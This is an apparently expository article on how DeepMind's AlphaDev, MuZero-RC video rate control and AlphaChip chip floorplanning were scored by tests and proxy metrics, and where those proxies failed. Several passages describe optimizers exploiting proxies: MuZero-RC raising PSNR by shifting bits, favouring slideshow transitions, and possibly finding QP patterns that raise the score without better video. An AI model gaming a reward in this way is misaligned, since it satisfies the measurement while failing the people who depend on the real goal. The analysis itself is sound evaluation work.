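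A sorting network can be tested on 0s and 1s alone, because a network that sorts every sequence of them sorts everything. Mankowitz and colleagues showed that this shortcut does not work for all assembly programs. They give a 26-instruction program that sorts all 16 sequences of four 0s and 1s but fails on 4, 3, 2, 1. They then proved that the shortcut is valid for programs that avoid certain conditional copies, which reduces the tests needed for six numbers from 4,683 to 64. A version of AlphaDev that used MuZero's learned dynamics model for speed then saved three instructions for six numbers, two for seven and one for eight.

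The VarInt decoder has a much weaker check. VarInt is a compact format for whole numbers that Google's Protocol Buffers use to send data between programs. The first bit of each byte is 1 if another byte follows, and the other seven bits hold part of the number. The number 300 takes two bytes, 10101100 and 00000010. To decode it, a program drops the first bit of each byte and reverses the order of the seven-bit groups, giving 0000010 0101100, which is 300 in binary.

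AlphaDev's decoder was about three times as fast as the human benchmark on single values, partly because of how it handles the continuation bit. The usual method uses one instruction to test the bit and another to clear it. AlphaDev's program instead adds a negative number (−128 for the first byte), which clears the bit if it was 1 and also sets a flag that later instructions can use.

The decoder does arithmetic with constants, so its behaviour depends on the input values and not just on their order. Mankowitz and colleagues scored it on 80 inputs that cover common uses, but a five-byte input has about a trillion possible values, and passing the tests does not show that the decoder is correct on the rest. The decoder is fast enough that engineers could test it on every possible input once the search is over, but doing this for each candidate during training would take far too long.

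### Program length and running time

Mankowitz and colleagues used program length as a proxy for running time in the fixed-size sorting routines, because length is easy to compute and running time is slow to measure and varies from run to run. These routines are branch-free, so the processor executes every instruction every time, and a shorter program usually takes less time. Among correct programs for sorting three to seven numbers, the correlation between length and running time was at least 0.98, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

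Program length is a poor proxy for running time in programs with branches, which are points where the processor takes one path or another. Only the instructions on the chosen path take time, and modern processors predict the path and lose time when the prediction is wrong. The correlation between length and running time fell to 0.65 for routines that accept up to three numbers, −0.02 for up to four and −0.68 for up to five, so in the last case longer programs tended to be faster. AlphaDev's program for a competitive coding problem had 29 instructions, compared with 13 in the human solution, but ran about 12% faster because it replaced multiplication with addition and subtraction.

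Length is an imperfect guide to speed even without branches. Ullrich and Hack timed all 5,602 of the shortest three-number programs they had found. All had the same number of instructions, but the fastest took 5.8 milliseconds to complete their test and the slowest took 10.9. The high correlation comes from comparing programs of different lengths, so it does not help to choose among the shortest ones. The instruction that the swap move saves is also one of the fastest, a copy between registers. Ullrich and Hack explain that modern processors handle such a copy by relabelling the registers, without using an arithmetic unit.

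For programs with branches, Mankowitz and colleagues rewarded measured speed directly. For each measurement, they ran the program on 10,000 random inputs and counted processor cycles. They took 1,000 measurements across several machines and used the fifth percentile, the value that 5% of measurements fall below. Interference from other software can make a program slower but hardly ever faster, so the low measurements are closest to its true speed. They used ten machines during training and 100 for the final comparison.

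AlphaDev can search without measuring every program's running time because its value network has one output for correctness and another that predicts running time. It measured fewer than 0.002% of the programs it generated. The final programs for sorting up to three, four and five numbers took 4–6% less time than the human benchmarks. The program for up to four numbers is faster because it is structured differently. The benchmark has a separate routine for each input length, while AlphaDev's program sorts the first three numbers and then, if there is a fourth, runs a simplified routine to put it in place.

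### Where the speed-up in the C++ library came from

The new routines for three, four and five numbers are part of libc++, the standard C++ library of the open-source LLVM project. Engineers translated AlphaDev's programs into C++, and LLVM's developers reviewed the result. *Introduce branchless sorting functions for sort3, sort4 and sort5* (Klauser, 2022) added them on 8 April 2022, more than a year before the *Nature* paper. For five numbers, the engineers used a 43-instruction program because it produced more efficient C++ than the 42-instruction one.

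Mankowitz and colleagues report speed gains of up to 70% for sorting five numbers and about 1.7% for lists of more than 250,000. The gain is much smaller for long lists because the short routines do only a small part of the work of sorting them. The gain also varied by processor. In their tests, sorting a list of 262,144 32-bit whole numbers took 1.7% less time on an ARM processor and 1% less on an Intel one, with no statistically significant change on an AMD one. Sorting as many decimal numbers on the Intel processor took 1.2% longer.

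The paper attributes the speedup to branch-free code and the swap move. Most of the gain probably came from the branch-free code, since the previous library code used branches. The library's new four-number routine, an ordinary sorting network without the swap move, cut the time for 32-bit whole numbers by 58–70%, while the three-number routine, which uses the move, cut it by 51–60%. Sorting networks were already an established way to write branch-free code, and Mankowitz and colleagues used them as their human benchmark.

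A test by Ullrich and Hack supports the same conclusion. They wrote a three-number sort in plain C++, which the compiler turned into branch-free code with the traditional 18 instructions. It took 6.6 milliseconds, while AlphaDev's 17-instruction program took 6.7. As part of a larger sorting program, the plain version was about 1% faster in one test and 2% slower in another.

The benefit also depends on the rest of the sorting program. *Understanding DeepMind's Sorting Algorithm* (Justine, 2023) reports putting C versions of the new routines into a simple sorting function, which ran 7% faster without them. This was one function on one computer, but it shows that a faster part does not always make the whole program faster. The official benchmarks used random data, on which branches are slowest because the processor cannot predict which path the program will take. Partly sorted data would probably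 show a smaller gain.

### Simpler searches

Mankowitz and colleagues compared AlphaDev with a stochastic search that makes random changes to a program and usually keeps those that improve its score. They gave the search at least as much computing power and time as AlphaDev. The search never found a correct sorting routine when it started from an empty program, but when it started from a near-optimal one, it matched AlphaDev's shortest routines for three, four and five numbers and used less computation.

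AlphaDev did better than random search on programs with branches, even when the random search started from a near-optimal program. AlphaDev examined at most 12 million programs, compared with up to 31 trillion for the random search. But the random search favored short programs, because timing each change would have taken too long. The researchers timed the correct programs it found only at the end, to pick the fastest. Length predicts speed poorly for these tasks, and shorter programs can even be slower, so the comparison partly reflects AlphaDev's better score, which it could use because its value network predicted running times.

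Ullrich and Hack used a form of A* search, without learning, for the branch-free routines. A* extends the most promising partial solution first. Their method tracks what a partial program does to every ordering of the numbers. It discards the program if an instruction erases one of the numbers in any ordering, and if two programs have the same effect, it keeps one. It favours programs that leave few distinct orderings. For example, putting one pair in order might reduce four orderings to two. The program is finished when only the sorted ordering remains.

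| Method | Three numbers | Four numbers | Five numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaDev | 6 minutes | 30 minutes | About 17.5 hours |
| Random search from a near-optimal program | 0.4 seconds | 0.6 seconds | About 5.8 hours |
| Ullrich and Hack's A* search | 0.1 seconds | 2.4 seconds | 11 minutes |

Ullrich and Hack's search for code to sort five numbers ran about 100 times as fast on a notebook computer as AlphaDev did on Google's specialized chips. The comparison is not exact. AlphaDev's full code was not available, so they used its published times, and their own task was somewhat easier because it left out loading and storing the numbers. Their fastest setting also discards some partial programs that could lead to a shortest solution.

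Even with these reservations, the result shows that short branch-free sorting routines can be found without game-style learning, although the search did need knowledge of the problem. Ullrich and Hack also tried several general-purpose solvers and planners, and none could produce a correct routine for four numbers. AlphaDev learned much of its guidance from its own games, and its disadvantage shrank as the task grew. For five numbers, both methods examined roughly six million candidates. Ullrich and Hack did not attempt the programs with branches, where AlphaDev's measured-speed reward was most useful.

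The choice of instructions also limited what AlphaDev could find. Processors have instructions that return the smaller or larger of two numbers, but AlphaDev's game did not include them. In Ullrich and Hack's tests, an ordinary sorting network built from these instructions sorted three numbers in 5.3 milliseconds, faster than the best program they found using AlphaDev's instruction set. Their search found a version that took 4.6 milliseconds. They also cite Cassio Neri, who found three-number programs with fewer than 17 instructions by using loops or instructions outside AlphaDev's set.

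### The routines in LLVM and Abseil

The January 2025 source code for LLVM's library still includes the sorting routines. *Reapply "Simplify the implementation of std::sort a bit"* (Klauser, 2024) reorganized the surrounding code in October 2024 but kept the branch-free routines and the swap move. The library uses these routines only to sort ordinary numbers in ascending or descending order. It uses the older branching code for text and for numbers sorted by another rule.

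LLVM's change log records that developers withdrew a different change to the same sorting function from version 16. They did so because the changed code could read outside the list's memory when a programmer supplied an inconsistent comparison rule. The C++ standard forbids such rules, but some existing programs had them. Tests that use only valid rules would not have found this problem, no matter how many orderings they covered.

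AlphaDev also produced a faster hash function, which turns a piece of data into a short code that a program can use to look up the data. Mankowitz and Michi (2023), in *AlphaDev discovers faster sorting algorithms*, report that the function was 30% faster on inputs of 9 to 16 bytes and that Google released it that year in Abseil, its open-source C++ library. Hashing has no single correct output to test against. A good hash function rarely gives two different inputs the same code, but tests on sample data can only estimate how often this happens, because it depends on the data people store.

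## Video compression, scored against past performance

A compressed video is an approximate copy of the original, with no single correct version to test against, and making the file smaller usually makes the copy worse. In February 2022, DeepMind announced that it had adapted MuZero to manage this trade-off for YouTube. Mandhane, Zhernov and colleagues (2022), in *MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression*, call the program MuZero-RC, for "rate controller". VP9 is a video format that YouTube uses widely. MuZero-RC scores a win when it compresses a video better than it did in its recent attempts at the same video, and a loss when it does worse.

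### One number for each frame

An encoder is the program that compresses a video, and DeepMind used libvpx, an open-source encoder for VP9. Libvpx saves space by predicting each block of a frame from the rest of that frame or from frames it has already encoded, then storing only the difference. It turns the difference into a list of numbers and rounds them to multiples of a step size. With a step of 4, the number 37 becomes 9 steps, or 36. With a step of 20, it becomes 2 steps, or 40, which is less accurate but usually takes fewer bits to store.

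The step size depends on the quantization parameter (QP), an integer from 0 to 255 that the encoder needs for every frame. A lower QP gives better quality but uses more bits. Choosing the QPs is called rate control. The user sets a target bitrate, in bits per second of video, and the rate controller tries to get the best quality without exceeding it.

Mandhane and colleagues measured quality by the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR):

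PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / MSE)

Mean squared error (MSE) is the average squared difference between the original and compressed pixel values. PSNR is measured in decibels (dB), and halving the MSE raises it by about 3 dB.

The budget covers the whole video, so bits used on one frame are not available for the others. A five-second clip at 512 kilobits per second has 2,560 kilobits, or about 17 per frame at 30 frames per second. Suppose the first 100 frames show a person talking and the last 50 show a football match. If the first 100 take 20 kilobits each, only about 11 are left for each of the football frames, which will look poor. A good rate controller would predict this and use fewer bits on the early frames.

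The encoder also predicts many frames from a few reference frames, so extra bits for a reference frame can improve every frame that depends on it. Mandhane and colleagues explain that classical methods such as integer programming don't work here, because the encoder provides no equation for how the QPs affect the result, and the only way to find out exactly is to encode the video.

libvpx goes through each video twice. On the first pass it collects statistics about every frame, such as the amount of motion. On the second it encodes the frames in order. MuZero-RC receives the first-pass statistics for the whole video, along with the target and the quality and size of the frames encoded so far. It therefore has evidence of a scene change long before the encoder reaches it.

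MuZero-RC has 256 possible moves, fewer than in Go, and libvpx still makes all the other encoding decisions. A poor choice of QPs can make a video blurry or too large, but any VP9 player can still play it. *Neural Rate Control for Video Encoding using Imitation Learning* (2020), an earlier Google project on the same problem, gives this as a reason learned rate controllers are easy to deploy. That project trained a network to imitate good QP sequences found by an evolutionary search. MuZero-RC learns from its own attempts instead.

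During training, MuZero-RC runs 200 MCTS simulations per frame, using a learned dynamics model in place of the encoder. Mandhane and colleagues found that, besides MuZero's usual predictions, they had to train the network to predict the quality and size of the last frame and of the finished video. A single win or loss at the end of a long sequence of frames probably gives the network too little information about how encoding works.

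### Why a weighted penalty failed

The usual way to handle a limit such as a bit budget is Lagrangian relaxation, which subtracts a penalty for exceeding the limit. The score becomes PSNR − λ × overshoot, where the overshoot is the actual bitrate minus the target and λ is a weight. During training, λ is raised when the system goes over the limit and lowered when it stays under.

Each video needs its own λ. Suppose that near the target bitrate, an extra 50 kilobits per second would improve a talking-head video by 0.1 dB and a sports clip by 1 dB. If λ sets the penalty for that increase at 0.5 dB, the first video scores best below its target and the second scores best above its target. No single λ would make both score best at their targets. The right λ also changes with the target, so training would need a separate λ for every combination of video and target.

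Mandhane and colleagues tested this by training a version of MuZero with a Lagrangian penalty. It took several rounds of tuning to get a stable version, which performed poorly, needing about 3.6 times as many bits as libvpx to reach the same PSNR. Fewer than 1% of its encodings came within 5% of the target. It went over the target in 26% of cases and left more than 5% of the budget unused in about 74%.

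This was one implementation of one penalty method, tuned by researchers proposing an alternative, so it does not rule out penalties in general. But the errors in both directions are what we would expect from a penalty weight that does not fit most videos.

### Scoring each encoding against earlier ones

MuZero-RC replaces the penalty with self-competition, in which an agent's score depends on whether it beats its own past performance. For each combination of video and target bitrate, the training program keeps a running average of the PSNR and another of the overshoot. The overshoot is negative when the encoding is under budget. After each new encoding, the program computes a return, the total reward for the attempt:

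Return = sgn(P − P_avg) · [O ≤ 0 and O_avg ≤ 0] − sgn(max(O, 0) − max(O_avg, 0))

P and O are the PSNR and overshoot of the new encoding, and P_avg and O_avg are the running averages. The function sgn gives +1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative one and 0 for zero. The square bracket equals 1 if both conditions hold and 0 otherwise.

The first part of the formula compares quality, but only if both the new encoding and the average are within budget. The second part compares how far each is over budget, counting anything within budget as zero. Here are three cases with a target of 512 kilobits per second (kbps):

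| Running average | New encoding | Quality part | Budget part | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 kbps, 38.0 dB | 510 kbps, 38.1 dB | +1 × 1 = +1 | −sgn(0 − 0) = 0 | +1 |
| 500 kbps, 38.0 dB | 520 kbps, 39.0 dB | +1 × 0 = 0 | −sgn(8 − 0) = −1 | −1 |
| 540 kbps, 38.0 dB | 520 kbps, 37.5 dB | −1 × 0 = 0 | −sgn(8 − 28) = +1 | +1 |

In the second case, the new encoding looks much better than the average but loses because it is slightly over budget. In the third, it is over budget by the same amount and looks worse than the average, but it wins because the average was further over. The agent therefore learns to meet the budget first and then improve quality. The average it has to beat also improves as the agent gets better.

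A gain of 0.01 dB over the average earns the same +1 as a gain of 1 dB. This puts every video on the same scale, however hard it is to compress, and keeps the return between −1 and +1, so MuZero's value rescaling is unnecessary. However, the agent maximizes its chance of beating the average rather than its expected quality. For example, a certain gain of 0.01 dB has an expected return of 1, while a 90% chance of gaining 1 dB with a 10% chance of falling short has an expected return of only 0.8. Repeated rounds partly make up for this, because small gains raise the average that the agent has to beat next.

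Scoring an agent against its own past performance predates MuZero-RC. *Ranked Reward* (2018) introduced a relative reward to give single-player problems some of the benefits of self-play. An attempt counted as a win if it exceeded a threshold set from the agent's recent scores across many problems. In *Policy-Based Self-Competition for Planning Problems* (2023), Pirnay, Göttl and colleagues point out that a shared threshold is unfair to hard problems, where even the best possible solution can count as a loss. They also apply this criticism to MuZero-RC, but it largely avoids the problem by keeping a separate average for each video and target.

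Keeping a separate average for each video and target increases the amount of training needed, because the agent has to encode every video several times at every target before the averages are informative. With 20,000 training videos and five targets, MuZero-RC maintained 100,000 averages for each of its two measures. Training generated 400 million frames, or about 27 encodings for each combination of video and target if a typical clip had 150 frames. Mandhane and colleagues acknowledge that the method might not scale to much larger collections, and suggest training a network to predict the averages instead.

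Pirnay and colleagues also object that a single number contains little information about how to do better. They instead have the agent play against an older version of itself that works on the same problem, and the agent's value network compares the two partial solutions at each step. They tested this on two standard problems, planning a delivery route and scheduling jobs on machines, but not on video. It beat the single-player methods they tested on both problems, even with half as many simulations.

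Self-competition still provides no opponent that looks for weaknesses, because the agent is compared only with two averages of its past performance. If a strange pattern of QPs raises PSNR without making the video look better, it counts as a win and raises the average PSNR that later encodings must match or beat.

### Tests against libvpx

Mandhane and colleagues trained MuZero-RC on 20,000 videos, each three to seven seconds long, at 480p resolution (480 lines of pixels). The target bitrates ranged from 256 to 768 kbps. Every training attempt encoded the video with libvpx itself, so the scores reflected the real encoder's output. Training took 15 hours on six of Google's AI chips, with 3,000 ordinary processor cores to run the encoder.

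"MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression" tested its agent on 3,062 five-second clips from a public collection of YouTube videos, resized to 480p. It compared the agent with libvpx's own rate control at nine target bitrates for each clip. In these tests, the trained policy network chose the quantization parameters without tree search.

The original agent gets no credit for using fewer bits once it is within budget. A variant, Augmented MuZero-RC, does get credit, because it replaces PSNR in the formula with PSNR − 0.005 × overshoot. An encoding that is 100 kbps under budget therefore gains 0.5 dB in the comparison. The weight of 0.005 is roughly the average gain in PSNR from one more kilobit per second across the training videos. A fixed weight failed as a penalty, but it works here because it only affects comparisons between encodings that are already within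 budget. Small changes to the weight made no significant difference.

| Measure | libvpx | MuZero-RC | Augmented MuZero-RC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitrate at equal PSNR | Baseline | −4.72% | −6.28% |
| Bitrate at equal SSIM | Baseline | −3.68% | −5.11% |
| Bitrate at equal VMAF | Baseline | −0.53% | −1.88% |
| Cases over the target | 64.0% | 20.3% | 16.1% |
| Cases over by more than 5% | 6.1% | 2.0% | 2.3% |
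| Cases within 5% of the target | 71.3% | 84.1% | 70.1% |

The first three rows give the average difference in bitrate between two encodings of the same quality, each using a different quality measure. The results are averages over five training runs. The 6.28% saving has a standard error of 0.19 percentage points, so it was consistent across runs.

The drop in overshoots from 64% to 16.1% overstates the improvement, because most of libvpx's overshoots were under 5% of the target, and Mandhane and colleagues say small overshoots are acceptable in practice. Larger ones fell from 6.1% to 2.3%. The augmented agent comes close to its target less often than the original, presumably because it leaves bits unused when they would add little quality.

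Individual clips show how MuZero-RC plans ahead. In one, the scene changes near the end. By then libvpx has almost used up its bit budget, so it encodes the last frames badly, while MuZero-RC saves bits during the first 140 frames and uses them after the change. In another, MuZero-RC improves a reference frame, which also improves all the frames after it. In *YouTube video streaming now using A.I. that mastered chess and Go* (Kahn, 2022), the DeepMind researcher Chenjie Gu describes an unexpected pattern in how MuZero allocates bits. Engineers usually give the most bits to the first frame of a scene and to a reference frame about ten frames later. MuZero often favoured only one of the two, and for many videos the other did not need many bits.

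These tests cover only short clips at one fairly low resolution, and they do not compare MuZero-RC with Google's earlier imitation-learning controller, which had also beaten libvpx.

### PSNR and what viewers see

The reward used only PSNR, so the other two measures help test whether the agent improved the video or only the PSNR. SSIM (structural similarity) compares patterns of brightness and contrast in small areas of the picture. VMAF, which Netflix developed, combines several measurements using a model fitted to viewers' ratings.

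The augmented agent did better than libvpx on PSNR, SSIM and VMAF, so on average it did not raise PSNR at the expense of the other two. But its saving was 6.28% by PSNR, 5.11% by SSIM and only 1.88% by VMAF. A video service that wanted to keep VMAF constant would have saved less than a third of the 6.28% in this test. The original agent saved only 0.53% by VMAF, about a ninth of its saving by PSNR.

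The way PSNR combines frames may explain part of the difference. PSNR depends on the average squared error, so the worse parts of a video affect the score most. If half of a video has a PSNR of 40 dB and the other half 30 dB, the whole video scores 32.6 dB. If both halves had 34 dB, it would score 34 dB. An agent that maximizes PSNR therefore has a strong incentive to move bits from good frames to bad ones, and Mandhane and colleagues observed this in several clips. Viewers might prefer the more even video, but a higher PSNR doesn't guarantee that.

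VMAF is also a proxy metric, and an encoder can raise it without raising PSNR. AOMedia's *SVT-AV1 v4.2.0* (2026), the release notes for an encoder that uses a newer format, lists a mode that aims to save about 15% by VMAF with minimal loss of PSNR, a much larger saving than any of MuZero-RC's. Mandhane and colleagues suggest that VMAF could replace PSNR in the reward. The agent would then probably save more by VMAF, but VMAF would no longer be an independent check on the result. Their paper reports no tests with human viewers, which would have been the most direct way to judge quality.

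Gu told Kahn that MuZero struggled with slideshows, which are among the simplest videos to compress. Viewers care about the slides, but MuZero often gave more bits to the transitions between them because those frames change the most. PSNR counts an error in a passing transition the same as an error in a slide that someone is trying to read. YouTube's engineers fixed the problem with hard-coded rules for slideshows. People had to notice the fault first, because nothing in the reward would have corrected it.

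### On YouTube

DeepMind's *MuZero's first step from research into the real world* (2022) reports an average bitrate reduction of 4% on a portion of the videos YouTube was serving to users. Anton Zhernov, one of the researchers, told Kahn that the system was in use on most of YouTube's videos.

The 4% figure comes from DeepMind, which did not publish the data behind it, the range of results or the quality measure it held constant, and says only that quality did not suffer. The figure is plausible given the published tests, but it can't confirm them, because YouTube's videos come in many lengths and resolutions and the deployed system included the extra rules for slideshows. Even a few per cent is a large amount of data for YouTube, because it encodes a popular video once and then sends it millions of times.

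In June 2023, Google DeepMind reported that it had extended MuZero's role to decisions about how the encoder groups frames and which frames it uses as references. This gives the agent more kinds of actions and more influence over how errors spread between frames. The company said the change led to further savings but gave no number. Four days later, Google DeepMind's *YouTube* (2023) repeated the 4% as the saving "at launch", so that figure does not measure the system's performance at the time of the article.

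The encoder software still supports a controller of this kind. The interface file in libvpx 1.16.0, Debian's *vpx_ext_ratectrl.h*, lets an outside program choose the QP of each frame, the grouping of frames, or both, the same two decisions that DeepMind gave to MuZero. The program can also return −1 for a frame's QP to let libvpx choose it. The file does not mention MuZero or show whether YouTube still uses it.

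YouTube has moved much of its viewing to AV1, the successor to VP9. According to Mediasat's *YouTube plans to switch to the AV2 video codec in early 2027* (2026), AV1 accounted for more than 90% of YouTube watch time as of March 2026. Lautier, in *AV2*, describes the same figure as the share of the catalogue, weighted by watch time, that is available in AV1. If so, some people may still receive those videos in VP9, for example on older devices. Either way, a 4% saving on VP9 probably affects a much smaller part of YouTube's traffic than it did in 2022.

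Mandhane and colleagues expected their method to work with other formats, since nothing in the reward is specific to VP9. AOMedia's *Add APIs to allow external rate control* lets an outside program set the QPs and the grouping of frames in libaom, AV1's main open-source encoder, almost exactly as in libvpx. In *libaom v3.14.0 Pinkie Pie Released*, Chang (2026) lists this interface as an experimental feature of the May 2026 version. Neither document mentions MuZero, and DeepMind's published savings are all for VP9.

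## Chip floorplanning, scored by a proxy cost

A chip layout, like a compressed video, has no single correct version, but a layout takes far longer to evaluate. Design software can take up to 72 hours, so Google researchers trained a layout program on a proxy cost that a computer can calculate almost instantly.

*Chip Design with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Goldie and Mirhoseini, 2020) presented the first version of the program that Google DeepMind named AlphaChip in 2024. *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2021), published in *Nature*, presented an improved version. Google has used AlphaChip's layouts in several generations of chips, but outside researchers dispute the claim that it beats older methods.

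### Placing one macro at a time

A chip consists of dozens of blocks, such as a memory controller or a compute unit. Each block contains macros, which are large ready-made components such as memory arrays, and standard cells, which are small logic gates. A modern block can have hundreds of macros and millions of standard cells. A file called a netlist records which components must be wired together. Macro placement means choosing positions for the macros so that the block is fast and compact, uses little power and leaves room for the wires.

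AlphaChip starts with an empty grid and places the macros one at a time, largest first, choosing a grid cell for the centre of each. The grids in Google's experiments averaged about 30 rows and 30 columns. AlphaChip rules out cells where the macro would overlap another or make an area too dense.

Once the macros are in place, a simpler program positions the standard cells. It groups them into a few thousand clusters, pulls connected components together as if the wires were springs, and pushes overlapping ones apart. The agent receives its only reward at this point. The reward is the negative of the proxy cost:

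Proxy cost = Wirelength + λ · Congestion + γ · Density

The wirelength term estimates the wire needed for each group of connected pins as half the perimeter of the smallest rectangle that contains them. For pins at (1, 2), (4, 3) and (2, 7), the rectangle is 3 wide and 5 high, so the estimate is 8. The congestion term measures how much of the wiring space is used in the most crowded cells, and the density term measures how full the fullest cells are.

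The weights λ and γ strongly affect how much wirelength counts in the proxy cost. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, report that the *Nature* paper sets both to 0.01, while Google's released code sets λ to 0.5 and γ to 1. Google engineers advised Cheng's team to use 0.5 for both. In one set of layouts the team tested, wirelength averaged 0.086, density 0.499 and congestion 0.835. With both weights at 0.5, the cost is 0.753 and wirelength makes up 11% of it, whereas with both at 0.01, wirelength would make up 87%.

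### A policy network without tree search

Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* compares AlphaChip to AlphaGo and AlphaZero because AlphaChip treats floorplanning as a kind of game. The algorithm is quite different, though, because AlphaChip has a policy network and a value network but does not use MCTS. It picks a grid cell at random, using the probabilities that the policy network assigns to the cells.

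AlphaChip learns by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method. The program completes a layout and compares its score with the value network's prediction. Training then makes the moves in that layout more likely if it scored better than predicted and less likely if it scored worse. PPO limits how much the policy can change in one update. AlphaChip has no search to imitate, so it learns which moves were good from the final scores alone.

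AlphaChip also uses what it learns on one chip block to place others, whereas AlphaZero does not transfer learning between games. For the main results in the *Nature* paper, Mirhoseini and colleagues pre-trained it for 48 hours on 20 blocks from Google's AI chips, called Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). They then fine-tuned it for up to six hours on each new block. Without fine-tuning, it can place a new block in under a second, but the placement is worse.

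MCTS would fit this problem. Each node of the tree would be a partly finished layout and each branch a possible position for the next macro, and a value network could judge unfinished layouts. Geng and colleagues published one such method in *Reinforcement Learning within Tree Search for Fast Macro Placement* (2024). In *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023, revised 2025), Cheng, Kahng and colleagues note that this paper and ten others on reinforcement learning for placement report results only on older designs from research contests and don't measure timing or power after the wires are in place. These papers therefore don't show whether tree search would improve a modern chip.

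### How well the proxy predicts the finished chip

Mirhoseini and colleagues call the output of commercial design software the "true reward". This software places the standard cells, routes the wires and calculates timing, power and area. The agent needs tens of thousands of examples to learn from, but each evaluation takes 72 hours, so 10,000 of them run one after another would take 82 years. The researchers therefore wanted a score they could compute in a few milliseconds.

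The proxy cost includes no timing analysis. Engineers measure timing by how late signals arrive relative to the clock, using both the worst delay and the total over all late paths. Mirhoseini and colleagues argue that wirelength is a reasonable stand-in because it correlates with timing and power. Markov (2023), in *The False Dawn*, objects that a few paths often determine a chip's timing, so a small change in macro positions can greatly affect it.

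Cheng and colleagues measured the relationship twice, using layouts of Ariane, a small open-source processor. They first used 15 AlphaChip layouts for an older 45 nm manufacturing process, and later 30 layouts for a 7 nm process. They report Kendall rank correlations, where 1 means the proxy cost ranks every pair of layouts correctly and 0 means it does no better than guessing.

| Final measurement | 15 layouts, 45 nm | 30 layouts, 7 nm |
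|---|---|---|
| Length of the routed wires | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| Power | 0.05 | 0.32 |
| Area | −0.01 | 0.06 |
| Worst delay | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Total delay | 0.05 | 0.09 |

A correlation of 0.40 means the proxy orders about 70% of layout pairs correctly. For total delay in the 7 nm test, it ordered only about 55% correctly. With as few as 15 layouts, chance alone often produces a correlation of 0.2.

Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, criticize the first of these tests for including only layouts with a proxy cost below 0.9, which excluded most of Cheng and colleagues' own results. They also object that it used a single design on an outdated process, and they cite Nvidia researchers who found that similar costs do correlate with final measurements. The cutoff matters because a proxy can separate bad layouts from good ones and still rank the good ones poorly. However,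 a successful optimizer chooses among good layouts, where selecting on an imperfect score is riskiest.

Other figures in the updated assessment are more favourable to the proxy. Cheng and colleagues trained AlphaChip nine times on the 7 nm Ariane to see how much the results varied. Across the nine resulting layouts, the rank correlation between proxy cost and total delay is about 0.7. For ten layouts of the same design produced by simulated annealing, it is about 0.3. These samples are too small to settle how good the proxy is.

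Comparing different methods on one design gives a less favourable picture. Simulated annealing makes random changes to a layout, such as swapping two macros, and accepts some that raise the cost early on but fewer as it continues. RePlAce, an academic program, spreads components out as if they were electric charges. The updated assessment gives these results for BlackParrot, a larger processor, at 45 nm:

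| Method | Proxy cost | Routed wire | Total delay | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated annealing | 0.878 | 28.9 m | 3,013 ns | 4,512 mW |
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 0.970 | 33.2 m | 1,487 ns | 4,569 mW |
| Commercial placer (Cadence) | 1.024 | 23.1 m | 356 ns | 4,429 mW |
| RePlAce | 1.151 | 26.9 m | 868 ns | 4,485 mW |
| Human expert | 1.263 | 25.9 m | 322 ns | 4,470 mW |

The layout with the lowest proxy cost has the worst total delay, while the human layout has the best total delay despite having the highest proxy cost. This is one of the more extreme cases, but the commercial placer produced the shortest wires in eight of the nine cases tested, even though it had a higher proxy cost than simulated annealing in all nine.

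### The *Nature* results and the first challenges

Mirhoseini and colleagues compared AlphaChip on five TPU blocks with RePlAce and with the layouts Google's engineers had made for an earlier TPU. They report that AlphaChip produced layouts "superior or comparable to those produced by humans in all key metrics". Its layouts had a smaller worst delay than the human layouts on all five blocks but a larger total delay on three. Their wires were shorter on three blocks and slightly longer on two. RePlAce took less than an hour on one processor, but the researchers judged its layouts for three blocks unusable because of delays or congestion.

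Another group at Google, working with outside researchers, challenged these results in *Stronger Baselines for Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning in Chip Placement*. They used 20 TPU blocks and 17 public circuits from IBM, and claimed that well-tuned simulated annealing beats Google's method. In one example Markov gives from the public circuits, the wires in AlphaChip's layout were 60% longer than those in RePlAce's.

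Google did not approve the study for publication. According to Goldie and colleagues, an internal committee decided in 2022 that the study's experiments did not support its conclusions. They also say they gave the committee short scripts that let AlphaChip do much better than the study reported and beat the study's version of simulated annealing.

At the University of California, San Diego, Cheng and colleagues ran Google's released AlphaChip code on Ariane, BlackParrot and a larger design, MemPool Group, each in 45 nm and 12 nm versions. Simulated annealing reached a lower proxy cost than AlphaChip in four of the six cases and had shorter wires in five, but AlphaChip had less total delay in four. Human experts did better than AlphaChip on the two larger designs. On all 17 IBM circuits, annealing had a lower proxy cost than AlphaChip, and RePlAce did better still.

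Markov's paper is a meta-analysis that compares the *Nature* paper with these two critical studies and contains no new experiments. Besides criticizing the proxy, he argues that placing macros one by one on a coarse grid is weak, because annealing can go back and swap macros. He also argues that the *Nature* paper's six-hour figure is misleading because it leaves out pre-training, and that RePlAce was designed for individual standard cells, not the clusters Google gave it.

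Markov gives weight to the agreement between the two critical studies, but neither is fully independent of him. Goldie and colleagues point out that he co-wrote *Stronger Baselines* without disclosing it in the meta-analysis. He does disclose that Andrew Kahng, a senior member of the San Diego team, supervised his doctorate and reviewed the *Nature* paper. Kahng also co-developed RePlAce. Goldie and colleagues are also not neutral, since they are defending their own program.

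Markov also alleged scientific misconduct, which Goldie and colleagues deny. They report that *Nature* investigated his concerns and found in their favour. In September 2024 the journal published an addendum to the paper instead of a correction.

### Tests with Google's released model

Goldie and colleagues object most strongly to the lack of pre-training in the San Diego study. They compare it to judging AlphaGo by a version that had never seen a game of Go. The comparison is slightly unfair, because Cheng and colleagues did train AlphaChip on each design from random weights, much as AlphaZero learns each game. But AlphaChip's main advantage is supposed to come from learning on other chips, which their test left out.

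The reply also objects that the study used 26 processes to generate layouts instead of Google's 512, and eight graphics processors instead of 16. It adds that some training runs stopped too early, and that the study's 45 nm and 12 nm designs are a poor guide to modern chips, where wires become congested at lower densities.

Google released a model pre-trained on 20 TPU blocks in August 2024, allowing a fairer test. For their updated assessment, Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned this model, raised the number of layout-generating processes to 256 and trained for twice as long as Google's instructions suggest. They kept eight GPUs, citing a Google paper that recommends a similar set-up. They also added 7 nm designs, including Google's version of Ariane, which they enlarged by combining two or four copies.

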